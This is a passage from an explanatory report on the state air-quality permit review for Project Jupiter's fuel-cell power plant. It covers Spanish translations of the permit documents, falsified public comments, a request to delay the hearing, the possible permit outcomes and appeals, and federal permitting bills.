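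Language access improved after the turbine applications. Buffalo's Fire reported that the law center had complained about heavy redactions in those applications and had asked for wider notice in English and Spanish, as well as at least 90 days between the state's analysis and any hearing. The department's list of permit documents for the fuel cells includes Spanish versions of the application, public notices, draft permit and statement of basis. The Spanish application arrived on May 8, 11 days after the English one.

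The list includes no Spanish version of the modeling review, which explains how the plant would affect the air residents breathe. Someone who reads only Spanish could therefore read the permit's limits but not the main evidence that those limits are safe. The December 7 hearing date was the first to give the public the 90 days that the law center had wanted for the turbine plants.

By July 6 the department had received about 22,500 comments, some submitted under the names of people who had not agreed to it. On July 9 the attorney general's office announced an investigation. False comments should not affect the outcome directly, because the department is supposed to decide based on evidence, not the number of comments on each side. But they could make useful comments harder to find and officials less willing to trust real ones. The department promised to include the reports of false comments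 in the record, and it updated its comment system in August.

### The October change and the request for delay

The July draft did not include the output cap that Oracle and Yucca proposed in mid-October. The department had noted in its May letter that a substantial change to an application during review can justify an extension.

On October 21, Bowling's *Data center Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing set for early December* (2026) reported that the hearing would begin on December 7 in Sunland Park. That was two weeks after the deadline for a decision. Neither the department nor the hearing officer would officially rule on the timeline, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026).

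Gentin (2026) reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing* that by November 5 the department and the developers had filed a motion to delay the hearing. Until then, the developers had pressed for speed. The most likely reason for the change is that the application, the modeling and the draft permit no longer matched. A permit based on an outdated analysis would be easier to overturn, and Yucca would bear the cost if it had already begun installing fuel cells.

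The motion was still pending on November 5, and the plant had no permit. Even a hearing that began on December 7 would probably not have produced a decision before February or March 2027 if the hearing officer kept the steps in the July order.

### What each outcome would mean

If the air permit is approved, Yucca could start building the power plant at once. An appeal would not normally stop the work, so opponents would have to ask for a separate order to halt it. The developers would still need gas, and Yucca would later need a Title V operating permit.

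Approval with conditions is the most likely result, because the July draft already contains limits, tests and reporting rules. Each condition would have the force of a state regulation. State law generally lets the department set emission limits only as strict as the air rules require or as the applicant has proposed. The department probably could not have imposed a 35% cut on its own, but it can make Yucca's offer of one binding. For the same reason, it would probably have to show that catalysts were needed to meet a standard before requiring them.

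To refuse the permit, the department would have to rely on one of the listed grounds, most plausibly a failure to meet an air-quality standard or to finish in a reasonable time. Yucca could appeal or submit a new design, which would restart the review. The data center could remain, but it would have no approved power source large enough to run it.

Anyone who took part in the permit case and is harmed by the decision would have 30 days to appeal to the Environmental Improvement Board. That includes Yucca, which could challenge a refusal or a permit condition, as well as environmental groups and residents. The board can uphold, change or reverse the decision after its own hearing, and the losing side can then go to the state Court of Appeals. Both appeals together could easily take more than a year.

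### Federal permitting bills

Heatmap's *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) uses Project Jupiter to examine a bill before Congress, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Changes to federal environmental reviews could help the pipeline but would do little for the air permit, which New Mexico handles under its own law.

The SPEED Act, which the House of Representatives passed in December 2025, would tell federal agencies not to study the effects of separate projects when they review an application. That would undercut Torrez's demand that the pipeline review include the data center. Even if the bill became law, the state would still have to hold its hearing and decide whether the fuel cells meet its air rules. Congress could change the federal thresholds by amending the Clean Air Act, but that law generally lets states keep stricter requirements.
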